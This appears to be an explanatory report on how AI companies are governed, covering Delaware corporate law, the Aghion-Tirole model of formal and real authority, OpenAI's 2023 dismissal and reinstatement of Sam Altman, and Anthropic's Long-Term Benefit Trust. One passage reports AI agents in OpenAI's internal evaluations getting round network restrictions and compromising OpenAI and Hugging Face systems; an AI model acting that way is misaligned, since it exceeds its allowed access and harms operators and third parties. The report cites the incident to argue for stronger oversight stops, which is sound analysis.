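# Formal powers and symbolic oversight in AI company governance

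## How an AI company is controlled and what counts as a power over it

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta have all appointed people to oversee the safety or ethics of their products, including directors on a safety committee, trustees, safety officers, outside evaluators and members of advisory councils. Some of these people can choose a company's directors, dismiss its chief executive or stop the release of a model. They have formal power, which is a right under a law, a charter, a contract or a binding policy to make or block a decision. Others hold advisory seats, and the company is free to ignore their recommendations. Job titles don't reliably show who has formal power, so identifying it requires some knowledge of company law.

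### Shareholders, directors and executives

Most of the relevant law is that of Delaware, the US state where Anthropic, OpenAI's business arm and many other large companies are incorporated. A company's charter is its founding document, and its bylaws are rules that rank below the charter. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The chief executive and other executives run the company day to day, and they ordinarily decide which models to train and when to release them.

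Shareholders own the company, but under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the business or directs those who do. Shareholders vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and charter changes, and otherwise influence the company by electing directors. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors of an ordinary company cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes a 2010 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, repeated this rule.

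A chief executive has no such protection, and the board can dismiss one by an ordinary vote. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the board is enough for a valid meeting, and a majority of the directors present can act for the whole board. On a board of nine, five directors can meet and three of them can carry the vote. To act without a meeting, all nine must consent in writing. The best-known test of this power at an AI company came after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023.

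### Arrangements that move control elsewhere

Founders and boards can alter this chain in several ways, and nearly every safety body at a frontier developer depends on one of them.

A board may delegate work to a committee of one or more directors. Within its remit, the committee can exercise the board's authority, except over bylaws and most matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. A safety committee made up of directors can therefore hold real power to stop a release, and OpenAI has described its Safety and Security Committee as having this kind of power. The board can ordinarily pass a new resolution to revoke authority it granted by resolution, but a committee whose authority rests on the charter is harder to weaken.

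Share classes offer a second route to control. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter permits shares with full, limited or no voting rights, and a company's charter may let the holders of one class elect some or most of the directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors, is an arrangement of this general type.

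A nonprofit parent has no shareholders, and the law gives its founders wide freedom over how to govern it. Its directors often choose their own successors. If such a nonprofit controls a business, its directors pick the directors of the business, and investors in the business cannot vote the nonprofit's board out. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the company through which OpenAI does business, in this way.

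A company can also limit its own actions by contract. The Delaware General Assembly's *DE SB313* lets a company agree, in a governance contract with current or prospective shareholders, to restrict or prohibit its own actions, as long as the contract does not contradict the charter. Legislators added this clause to the Delaware Code after a 2024 court ruling, in a case called Moelis, went against an agreement of this sort. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) reports that the state's highest court has since reversed that ruling without reaching the merits, because the shareholder sued too late, nine years after the company signed the agreement. The clause covers contracts with shareholders, so a safety body that owns no shares would need another legal basis for a veto, such as an ordinary contract for services or a place in the charter.

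Two other roles carry no vote. A board observer may attend board meetings and read the board's papers. An advisory council meets on its own and sees only what the company chooses to show it.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains loyalty as acting in good faith for the company and not for oneself. This includes seeing that the company has policies for obeying the law and monitoring whether senior management follows them. Care means making informed decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume in the directors' favour. If most of the directors have no conflict of interest and they act carefully and in good faith, a judge will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out badly. A judge will usually intervene over the duty of care only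 for gross negligence.

This gives directors wide discretion over AI safety. Delaware expects them to read management's reports critically, but its statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees report. A director runs little legal risk by approving a release on the strength of management's safety summary, or by reading the same summary and voting to wait. The duty to monitor compliance concerns regulatory law, so it does not obviously cover a company's voluntary safety promises.

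OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. This requirement is closer to a permission than a strong constraint, because the directors owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit, and a decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.

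Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At a private company worth $1 trillion, a 2% holding would cost $20 billion, so a stock market listing would let many more people sue. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, reports that the first Delaware ruling on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations came on July 29, 2026. Shareholders had challenged a financing deal that would raise two investors' stake in a company from about 25% to nearly 85%. The judge dismissed the claims, holding that the directors' task could not be simply to get shareholders the best price. One financing dispute is weak evidence of how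 a court would treat a dispute over safety. Still, the ruling gives directors who want to put safety ahead of revenue considerable legal protection, though it gives nobody outside the company a way to make them do so.

### Four kinds of power

Appointment and removal power is the right to choose and dismiss directors or the chief executive. It gives its holder indirect influence over every decision the company makes. For example, someone who can replace the chief executive cannot directly block the release of a particular model, but can threaten to replace the chief executive over it.

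A release veto is the right to delay or stop the release of a model against management's wishes. It differs from two vetoes that apply before release. A veto over training applies before the model exists, when the company has spent the least on it and knows the least about it. A veto over internal use applies once the model exists and employees want it to write code, run experiments or act as an autonomous agent on the company's own computers. A release veto applies when the company has the most test results and is under the most commercial pressure.

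The difference between these vetoes matters in practice. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., October 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, describes an incident between May and July of that year. AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A person who could only block public releases could not have used that power, because no release was involved. The paper therefore proposes separate stops for starting a training run above a given amount of computing power, releasing a model above a given level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment).

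An information right is an enforceable claim to see internal documents, test results or staff. A briefing that management gives voluntarily is weaker than a right, however detailed it is. Shareholders have a weak information right. Under section 220, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, they may inspect company records for a proper purpose after making a written demand under oath. Directors have a much stronger right. An audit right also lets the holder check the evidence or appoint someone else to check it. Without an audit right, an overseer may see every slide about a dangerous-capability test and still not know whether the test was sound.

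Budget authority is control over money, staff or computing power that management cannot withdraw at will. A promised budget that an executive can redirect next quarter does not count. Computing power is included because safety researchers cannot test large models without it.

### Formal and real authority

Someone can hold a formal power and have almost no influence. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the standard explanation for this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their account, real authority goes to whoever has the information.

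Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who does the work. One of their examples is a board and its management, so this section calls the two the overseer and management. There are several possible projects, and at most one can go ahead. Neither side knows at the start which projects are good, but the overseer finds out with probability E and management with probability e. Each side can raise its probability by putting in more effort, and the effort needed rises steeply as the probability approaches certainty.

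If the overseer is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever management thinks. If only management is informed, it proposes its own favourite and she approves it, because that project benefits her on average and a blind choice might turn out terribly. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. So the overseer's choice prevails with probability E and management's with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are their respective probabilities of being informed.

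If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the overseer gets her way 20% of the time. Management gets its way 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, and in the remaining 8% no project goes ahead. The overseer could overrule management in every case, yet management chooses 72 of every 92 projects that proceed. If the overseer becomes better informed and E rises to 0.5, she gets her way 50% of the time and management 45%, even though nobody's legal rights have changed.

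How much she loses by this depends on how closely her interests match management's. Aghion and Tirole write α for the share of the overseer's best possible payoff, B, that she can expect from management's favourite project. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the burden of her own effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. With the numbers above, that is about 0.85B if α is 0.9 and 0.56B if α is 0.5. In the model, her incentive to investigate is proportional to 1 − αe, which is 0.19 when α is 0.9 and 0.55 when α is 0.5. An overseer who believes that management shares her aims will therefore rationally investigate less, which makes her less likely to notice if she is wrong.

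Real authority shifts further towards management when overseers have too many matters to supervise, because they learn less about each, and when decisions are urgent, because they get only a cursory look. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who take an interest only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report because they have no time to do anything else. A safety committee that receives its first evidence in the week of a planned release is in much the same position.

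They also describe an arrangement that resembles the power to dismiss a chief executive. Management acts without prior approval, and the overseer can step in afterwards, but doing so causes a large loss of its own. She will therefore step in only when leaving things alone would cause a larger loss, so management prevails in smaller disagreements.

The model leaves out much that matters for AI. In it, an uninformed overseer says yes because even a project she would not have chosen is worth at least as much to her as no project. That assumption fails where a release might do serious harm, as Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote. If one of the projects would cause a loss, an overseer who knows nothing can withhold approval until management produces evidence that its proposal is not the loss-making one. This is probably the paper's most useful point for anyone designing a safety veto. An uninformed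 overseer has some real authority under the rule "no release without evidence" but next to none under "release unless someone objects".

The basic model also assumes that the overseer makes her own inquiries, although real overseers mostly learn what management tells them. In an extension of the model, management withholds useful information when its aims are far from the overseer's, which is when she most needs it. The model also leaves out dismissing the overseer, cutting her staff and threatening to resign in protest at her decision, which are among the most common ways of defeating her in practice. The figures of 0.2 and 0.9 are illustrations, since nobody has measured E or e at a frontier developer.

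### Five questions about any safety power

The first question is who can act alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can stop a system, and they don't count the right to recommend stopping or to request a delay. They want a named person because, they argue, responsibility spread over a committee tends to vanish. As far as they could see in October 2026, no frontier laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything.

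Some powers can be used at any time, and others only when a model crosses a stated threshold. A company can grant a veto of the second kind but set the threshold so that no model ever meets it. Procedural rules can also make a power unusable. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a body that can meet only at the company's request will be useless in an emergency.

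The holder of a power needs information and staff to use it well. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can skew what an outside board sees by withholding material, sending it late or burying the important part in a long document. They suggest cross-checking several sources and expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective. Board members' time is also limited, since none of the external ethics boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work. Skewed information and limited time are both reasons to expect a low E in Aghion and Tirole's model, where E is the probability that the holder of formal authority is informed.

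Many safety bodies are weaker than they look because others can override their decisions or remove the people who made them. Schuett and colleagues distinguish external boards, which are separate legal entities with a contract, from internal ones, whose members are employees. An external board's decisions can bind the company if both sides agree to that in the contract. Even then, the board cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override the board, for example by the same majority that the external board needed for its decision. For an internal board, they think binding decisions are "very difficult, if not impossible", because senior management can disband it at any time. This conclusion applies to bodies made up of staff but not to a committee of directors, which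 is internal in the everyday sense yet exercises the legal authority of the board of directors.

Members of a body without binding powers can still put pressure on a company by publishing their advice or resigning publicly. Employees can also threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign. Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding powers to reduce risk more than boards without them, but they also expect most companies to refuse them. Both are specialists' judgments without comparative data to support them, though the second is plausible. In 2023 they knew of only one AI ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and its binding decisions concerned content moderation on Facebook and Instagram.

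The power to remove board members and the power to pay them can both be used to influence a board. Schuett and colleagues would allow a company to remove a board member only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of a substantive decision. They also warn that a company that pays a board directly can use the money as leverage. Rosenbacke and colleagues would test any supervisor inside a laboratory by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

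The last question is whether anyone has used or tested the power. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a stop nobody has exercised or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and they would rather a company admitted to having stopped nothing than described a process. They cite Credit Suisse as a warning. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers over the bank, voiced concerns for years and used many of its milder measures, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The paper is a proposal, not a study of results, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of the kind it recommends.

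The standard is still a good one, but Aghion and Tirole add a qualification. An overseer may hold back on purpose, to build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, and staff who expect a refusal may never make the proposal. A veto with no recorded use could therefore be very strong or have almost no force, and counting refusals will not show which. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that such a count should not be treated as a score. They would rather know how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. In place of a real stop, they would accept an independently observed drill, which a company could run without waiting for a dangerous model.

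## The OpenAI board that dismissed its chief executive in 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss him, and no investor could overrule it. Four days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had acted against him were leaving the board. An unusual amount of evidence about these events is public, largely because of a lawsuit in which many of the participants testified under oath. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, brought the suit.

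### A board that no investor could remove

Three of the board's six members were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of the dismissal that the independent directors held no equity. Because the outsiders held only half the seats, they needed at least one executive's vote to remove Altman.

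Investors had no vote because OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. According to Gulf Times' *In AI, capital wins again*, OpenAI raised only $130 million in three years against a goal of $1 billion, so it set up for-profit subsidiaries that could take investors' money. The investors became limited partners, who share in the profits but cannot vote, and a company wholly owned by the nonprofit managed the partnership. Microsoft invested $13 billion through another subsidiary and received no formal control rights. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes this as typical when a charity owns a business, because a board seat for investors would look like a conflict of interest.

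The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) adds that investors accepted a cap on their profits of up to one hundred times their investment. OpenAI advised them on its website to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". Employees also received equity, and Microsoft supplied the computing power. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The two groups with the most leverage over the company had no say over its board.

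### Finding the votes and the evidence

In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his questioning in October 2025, Sutskever says that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's dismissal. He was waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession, for different reasons, which changed the balance of the board. The board had held the legal right to dismiss Altman all along, but whether it could use that right depended on who its members were.

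By then Sutskever was discussing Altman with the three outsiders, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and sent it to the three as a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified at the trial that he gathered evidence for about a year, which suggests a more deliberate effort than he described in the deposition.

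Most of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said he got most or all of the screenshots from her, and some of the stories had reached her from other people. He didn't check them with the executives they concerned, which he said had not occurred to him. The memo suggested several people for the board to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up. He said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

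The four directors had also disagreed among themselves. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea, but weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

In a short public statement on November 17, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was supposed to stay on as an employee.

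### What the directors say they were not told

Toner later supplied some of the missing examples. In an interview on The TED AI Show, reported by Fortune (2024), she accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She repeated this in testimony for the Musk trial, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, wrote that Toner said this hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Toner had come to believe that Altman was "not motivated" to help the directors oversee him.

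In the 2024 interview, Toner gave the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies, as another example. She said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI but had not told the board that he owned the fund. OpenAI says his ownership was a temporary legal arrangement and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Even if that is right, directors judging whether a colleague is independent would want to know about the ownership.

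McCauley testified that the directors' main way of overseeing the business was "being called into question" because they had little confidence in what they heard, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She also mentioned undisclosed potential conflicts of interest and an occasion when Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Murati made a similar complaint about Altman's dealings with executives. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

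Altman disputes the charge of dishonesty. At the trial he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Their expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that if this happened, a board could not accept it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever's memo had made a related charge about what Altman told Murati regarding the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. In his deposition, however, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had opposed it. He had thought at the time that he knew, based on secondhand information.

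No court has ruled on whether Altman deceived the board, although the testimony is sworn and several witnesses agree on the general pattern. In Musk's suit against OpenAI, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to find that he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits. The judge adopted their finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

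The directors' right to information helped them little, because a director has to know that something exists before asking for it, and most of the complaints are about things that Altman did not volunteer or described misleadingly. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had a low chance of being informed and had begun to doubt that Altman shared their aims. To dismiss him, they only had to decide that they could no longer rely on what he told them; they didn't have to judge whether any particular model was dangerous.

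### From dismissal to return

Brockman resigned on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relays reports that three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to cheer, but he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

That weekend the executives met the board and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. The remark is a defensible reading of the charter, since a nonprofit formed to benefit humanity has no duty to keep a particular company alive, but it was unlikely to reassure people whose jobs and savings depended on that company. Sutskever himself thought that destroying OpenAI at that moment was "definitely"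 not consistent with the mission.

The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled the others as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This is his recollection alone, but if it is accurate, the board was considering a merger only after it had dismissed the chief executive.

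Murati, whose screenshots had filled the memo, now pressed for Altman's reinstatement. On November 19 the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. He made this demand within two days of his appointment.

Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* records that it assured positions for everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also demanded changes to the nonprofit's governance, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, report that 700 of 770 employees, or about 91%, threatened to leave for Microsoft.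 *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* gives more than 750 signatures, perhaps a later count. Sutskever also signed, and Fortune (2026) reports from his testimony that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

Money was also at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, some investors began pulling out and considered valuing the equity at zero. When the sale went through in February 2024, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital bought shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. If the company survived, shares worth $1 million at the old valuation would be worth about $2.8 million at the new one.

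By November 21 the board had agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Neither Altman nor Brockman was on the initial new board. Fortune (2023) reported on November 29, when the change became formal, that OpenAI was still discussing how Sutskever could continue to work there.

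### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee an inquiry into the dismissal. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, as Taylor explained in OpenAI's *Sam Altman returns as CEO* (2023). OpenAI said in March 2024 that the firm had held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

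WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal followed from a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the board and Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) adds that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", in the words of Best of AI's *Review completed, Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*. After receiving the findings, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

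A board needs no proof of misconduct to dismiss a chief executive, so the finding that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal leaves open whether dismissing him was wise. News coverage often overstated this finding by saying it cleared him. The finding about the board's discretion matters more here, because it confirms that the directors had the power they used. There is some reason for caution about the inquiry's independence, since the two directors who supervised it had joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he said he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

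Writers still disagree about whether the dismissal was about safety. Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, attributes it to safety concerns, and Fried and Reiter write that it was "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". At the trial, Toner cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. These explanations overlap, because some of the information the directors had stopped trusting was about safety procedures, and a board needs to trust that information to oversee safety. There is no sign, however, that the directors thought a particular product too dangerous to sell, which fits WilmerHale's finding.

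### The argument that the power was illusory

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* contains the most developed version of this argument. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder who plans to run the company in a harmful way offers a shareholder $1,000 more than her shares are worth, and she would pay $50,000 to prevent the harm. If her decision has a one-in-a-million chance of settling the outcome, refusing is worth only five cents to her, so she sells. Directors who foresee this adopt the profitable but harmful policy themselves to keep the bidder away.

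Founders can block this process by taking power away from shareholders, as OpenAI did, but the Harvard Law Review chapter argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong group. OpenAI gave equity to its employees and to Microsoft, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", meaning parties that own a large claim on future profits and also supply something the company cannot replace. The company keeps running when an ordinary shareholder sells, but it may not survive losing its researchers or computing power. On this view, the board's legal rights made little difference because it had to give in or risk destroying the company.

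Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, made a related argument within weeks of the dismissal, which Matteo Gatti summarizes in a Jotwell review (2024). Investors could not vote, but Microsoft could hire Altman and his team, which was close to "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders. However tightly a company binds itself, its people can still take their knowledge to a firm with no such restrictions. Tighter rules would not solve the problem, because a company that had truly given up profit would lose the competition for capital to rivals with vaguer commitments. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his conclusion that governments will have to regulate catastrophic risks from AI, because good corporate governance can help only during a transition.

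The speed of the collapse and the number of people who signed the letter support this view, but the behaviour of Murati and Sutskever is perhaps better evidence. They had assembled the case against Altman and knew it better than almost anyone, yet both ended up backing his return. Sharing the full memo with everyone else might therefore not have been enough.

It is less clear that money drove the revolt. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about the board's miscalculation, and employees may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at a decision that nobody would explain. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. In 2026, ABC7 News reported his estimate that his stake was then worth about $7 billion. Startups commonly pay their staff in shares, and their boards still dismiss chief executives. OpenAI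 differed because it had a partner with the money to hire the whole workforce and a strong interest in doing so. Microsoft's offer meant that employees had almost nothing to lose by signing the letter, which made their threat believable.

The board could not make the dismissal last, but "illusory" is also too strong a word for its power. Altman did lose his job, and the directors appointed two successors without asking any investor. He could return only after the remaining directors agreed, and in exchange they obtained an inquiry and a board without him.

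### The argument that the board misused a real power

WilmerHale's findings support this argument most directly. Gerut (2024) reports in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the firm concluded the directors had not realised the dismissal would "destabilize" the company and had acted without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Nadella was harsher, calling the dismissal "amateur city" and testifying that he never got clarity about the lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella was not an impartial witness, because Microsoft had a commercial interest in Altman's return, but Shear, who had no history at OpenAI, also asked for evidence of the lack of candour.

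The board had a reason for its secrecy. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have stopped the discussions once he heard of them, consulting employees or Microsoft beforehand could have ended the attempt to remove him. That reason no longer applied once the board announced its decision. The directors then needed to persuade hundreds of people quickly, but they did not publish their 52-page memo. Publishing it would probably have exposed Murati as its main source while she was running the company. A better-prepared board would have found evidence it could show to others and secured its interim chief executive's support before it voted.

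Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, accept that the board had real power and think that was the problem. They call the directors "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors and answer to nobody. They argue that such guardians can harm both investors and their own cause by doing too much, whereas the usual worry is that they will do too little. Their other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors announced, against the wishes of its owner Unilever, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them the next year and enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

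At OpenAI, they argue, the guardians nearly wiped out the investors and may also have made the company less safe, because its most safety-oriented researchers eventually left to start competitors. They name Sutskever and Murati. The claim about investors is well supported, but the one about safety is weaker. Murati had led the development of ChatGPT and isn't an obvious example of a safety-oriented researcher, and Sutskever testified that he left in 2024 because he had a new vision that better suited a new company. Two failures are also a small sample for concluding that fully independent guardians are dangerous.

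Tallarita instead attributes the board's weakness to its membership. He suspects that the old board had too many AI experts, and recommends directors with more "cognitive distance" from the people who build AI. He also criticizes the replacements, mainstream business figures who may be too close to the industry in another way.

Better preparation would probably have helped the board a good deal at the start, when employees were deciding whether to trust it, and less once Microsoft had made its offer. How much it would have helped cannot be determined from the evidence, because the week cannot be rerun with a better-prepared board.

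### Effects that outlasted the reversal

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes one former director as saying the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". By that standard, the immediate results were poor. Altman returned as chief executive after four days and rejoined the board in less than four months, and the directors most willing to confront him were gone. The chapter treats their successors, mostly senior figures from government and the technology industry, as part of the company's shift toward commercial goals.

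The nonprofit kept its formal power. Three years after the dismissal, Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, can appoint and remove every director of the business. The company recorded this power in a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, which also covers the Safety and Security Committee's authority to halt a release. Fried and Reiter cite the same rights as proof that the restructuring does little to reduce the risk of another meltdown.

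The agreement followed from the attorney general's review of a corporate conversion two years after the dismissal, and there is little evidence that the 2023 directors deserve credit for its terms. Tallarita argued in 2024 that attorneys general were usually the only people who could enforce a nonprofit director's duties, and that they were too busy and understaffed to do it. The agreement qualifies that argument, since an attorney general intervened at OpenAI before the conversion was complete. Musk's attempt to enforce the mission as a private donor failed because he had waited too long.

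The dismissal also left a detailed public record of how a chief executive can keep a board uninformed and what the directors did about it. Future directors, chief executives and investors can all learn from that record. Employees' leverage may also have grown. The Harvard Law Review chapter reports that OpenAI moved towards more frequent share sales to appease current and former staff. More frequent sales let employees take some of their money out earlier, so they have less to lose in a crisis, but also make it more likely that the next attempt to remove a chief executive will come just before a sale.

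## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the power to choose directors

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman did not answer to shareholders, because OpenAI's nonprofit parent has none. Anthropic has shareholders, who have included members of the public since November 2026. To keep them from controlling the board, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company but choose most of its directors. With one partial exception, the trustees can't stop a release themselves. Their influence depends on the directors they choose and on who can overrule them.

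### A shareholder with no interest in profit

When Anthropic presented the trust in 2023, it justified it by pointing to externalities, the harms or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who did not agree to it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company over price and terms, but members of the public who might be harmed by an AI catastrophe have no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the risk. The directors of a public benefit corporation may take those people into account. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. It therefore created the trust as what it called "a different kind of stockholder" that would hold directors to the mission.

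Anthropic created the trust with extreme events in mind and did not expect the trustees to take part in ordinary commercial decisions. It suggested, for example, that the trust could make sure the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, explain its legal form in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means that it pursues an aim, in this case the company's own, rather than managing property for particular beneficiaries as most trusts do. The trustees have to make sure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, so they are not free to treat safety as the only thing that matters.

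Under the lawyers' plan, the trust's share of the board grew in stages, from one director out of five to two and then three. The trust was slow to fill the first seat. According to AI Lab Watch's 2024 blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust was due to elect a director in September 2023, but its choice of Jay Kreps, a technology executive, became public only in May 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) dates the trust's right to fill four of them to February 2026.

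### The share classes after the listing

A company must file a detailed description of itself with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
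| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

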